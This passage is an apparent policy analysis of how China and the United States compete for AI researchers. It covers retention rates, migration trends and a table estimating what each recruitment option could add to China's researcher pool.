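If automation gave a Chinese laboratory anything close to a tenfold gain, hiring a few hundred foreigners would matter little by comparison. But the laboratory would need very good models and enough chips to run them, so automation would make China's chip shortage matter more. It could also make the few people who decide what the AI systems should work on more valuable. China might then have less reason to recruit many foreigners and more reason to pursue a few exceptional ones.

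### Which country is more vulnerable?

About two thirds of elite AI researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad, so the country depends on people it may stop admitting. The number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to a Stanford report cited by Fortune. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that the university now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

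America would not lose its lead in foreign talent quickly. Most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in America, which Sheehan told KrASIA was "honestly quite surprising". A drop in arrivals would first reduce the number of doctoral students and would take years to affect senior staff.

America would find it difficult to replace Chinese researchers, however. India produced only 5 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2022, according to Brookings, and the Carnegie Endowment found that India's share had fallen by 2 percentage points by 2025. China's falling birth rate is therefore a problem for America too, because it will shrink America's largest source of foreign researchers.

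China depends on persuading researchers to stay. Each percentage point of retention equals about 59 researchers in the sample. If the rate fell from 69 to 63 percent, and those who left chose destinations in the same proportions as today's emigrants, China would lose its lead over the United States in the number of researchers working in each country. If the rate returned to its 2022 level of 57 percent, the United States would be well ahead.

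China's ability to keep its researchers also depends partly on American policy. 凤凰网 reports that Damien Ma, writing in The Washington Post, advised the United States to revoke the 2020 proclamation that keeps out some Chinese graduate students. If it did, more of China's best graduates might leave, and Beijing could do little to prevent this without restricting their travel. The effect would be limited because China now trains many capable researchers who never go abroad. According to the Hoover Institution study that Hsiao describes, this is also why America can no longer close the talent gap with visa curbs and export controls alone.

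America can change its visa rules fairly quickly, which makes its weakness easier to fix or worsen than China's. China would find it harder to make itself attractive to foreigners.

### What could Beijing do?

China has made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority, according to The Straits Times. Recruiting foreigners is one way to get more researchers, but probably not the most productive. The table shows roughly what each option could add to a sample the size of Carnegie's. The assumed changes are illustrations rather than forecasts.

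| Option | Assumed change | Extra researchers | Compared with the 4,170 now in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Rises from 69 to 77 percent, South Korea's rate | 470 | 11% |
| Returnees | A tenth of Chinese-origin researchers abroad return | 180 | 4% |
| Foreign students | They add a tenth to the number of student researchers | 200 | 5% |
| Laboratories abroad | They hire another 1 percent of the researchers outside China | 60 | 1.5% |
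| Wider immigration | China attracts graduates of third countries at a quarter of the American rate | 150 | 4% |

The first two rows overlap because returnees also count towards retention. Without the returnees' row, the other options would together add about 880 people, or 21 percent. By the formula above, that would speed up research by about 11 percent, roughly as much as 25 percent more computing power would.

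China would gain most from retaining more researchers, and it already has much of what that requires, such as good universities and a strong job market. Better working hours and more freedom for young researchers would probably help. Confiscating passports might raise retention for a while but could backfire later.

Who returns to China matters more than how many do, because another Yang Zhilin could contribute more than the other 179 people in that row. Established researchers already have their own laboratories, so China would have to offer them something they lack, and in AI that is unlikely to be computing power.

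Foreign students are the most promising source of foreign researchers. They can learn Mandarin and make contacts before they look for a job, and Tsinghua already seems to have places to fill. The estimate of 200 uses Digital Science's finding that students make up 47 percent of AI researchers in China. China would keep the benefit only if enough foreign students stayed after graduating, so it should give them easy access to work permits and permanent residence. Students who arrive in the next few years would be experienced researchers by the 2040s, when the number of young Chinese scientists may be falling.

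Chinese companies' laboratories abroad could start hiring much sooner, and if American rules allow it, they might be able to rent chips that the companies can't import. But Beijing is increasingly concerned about technology leaving the country, so it may be reluctant to let companies do important work overseas.

Wider immigration would require the biggest political change. China would have to offer ordinary skilled foreigners a realistic path to permanent residence and let their partners work, despite public anger like that over the K visa. This would be hard to justify for 150 AI researchers. Nor would it solve the country's demographic problem, since the population aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million in 2025, according to BOFIT. A government worried mainly about AI could get most of the benefit from a narrower scheme that gives permanent residence to foreigners who complete a doctorate in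 China.
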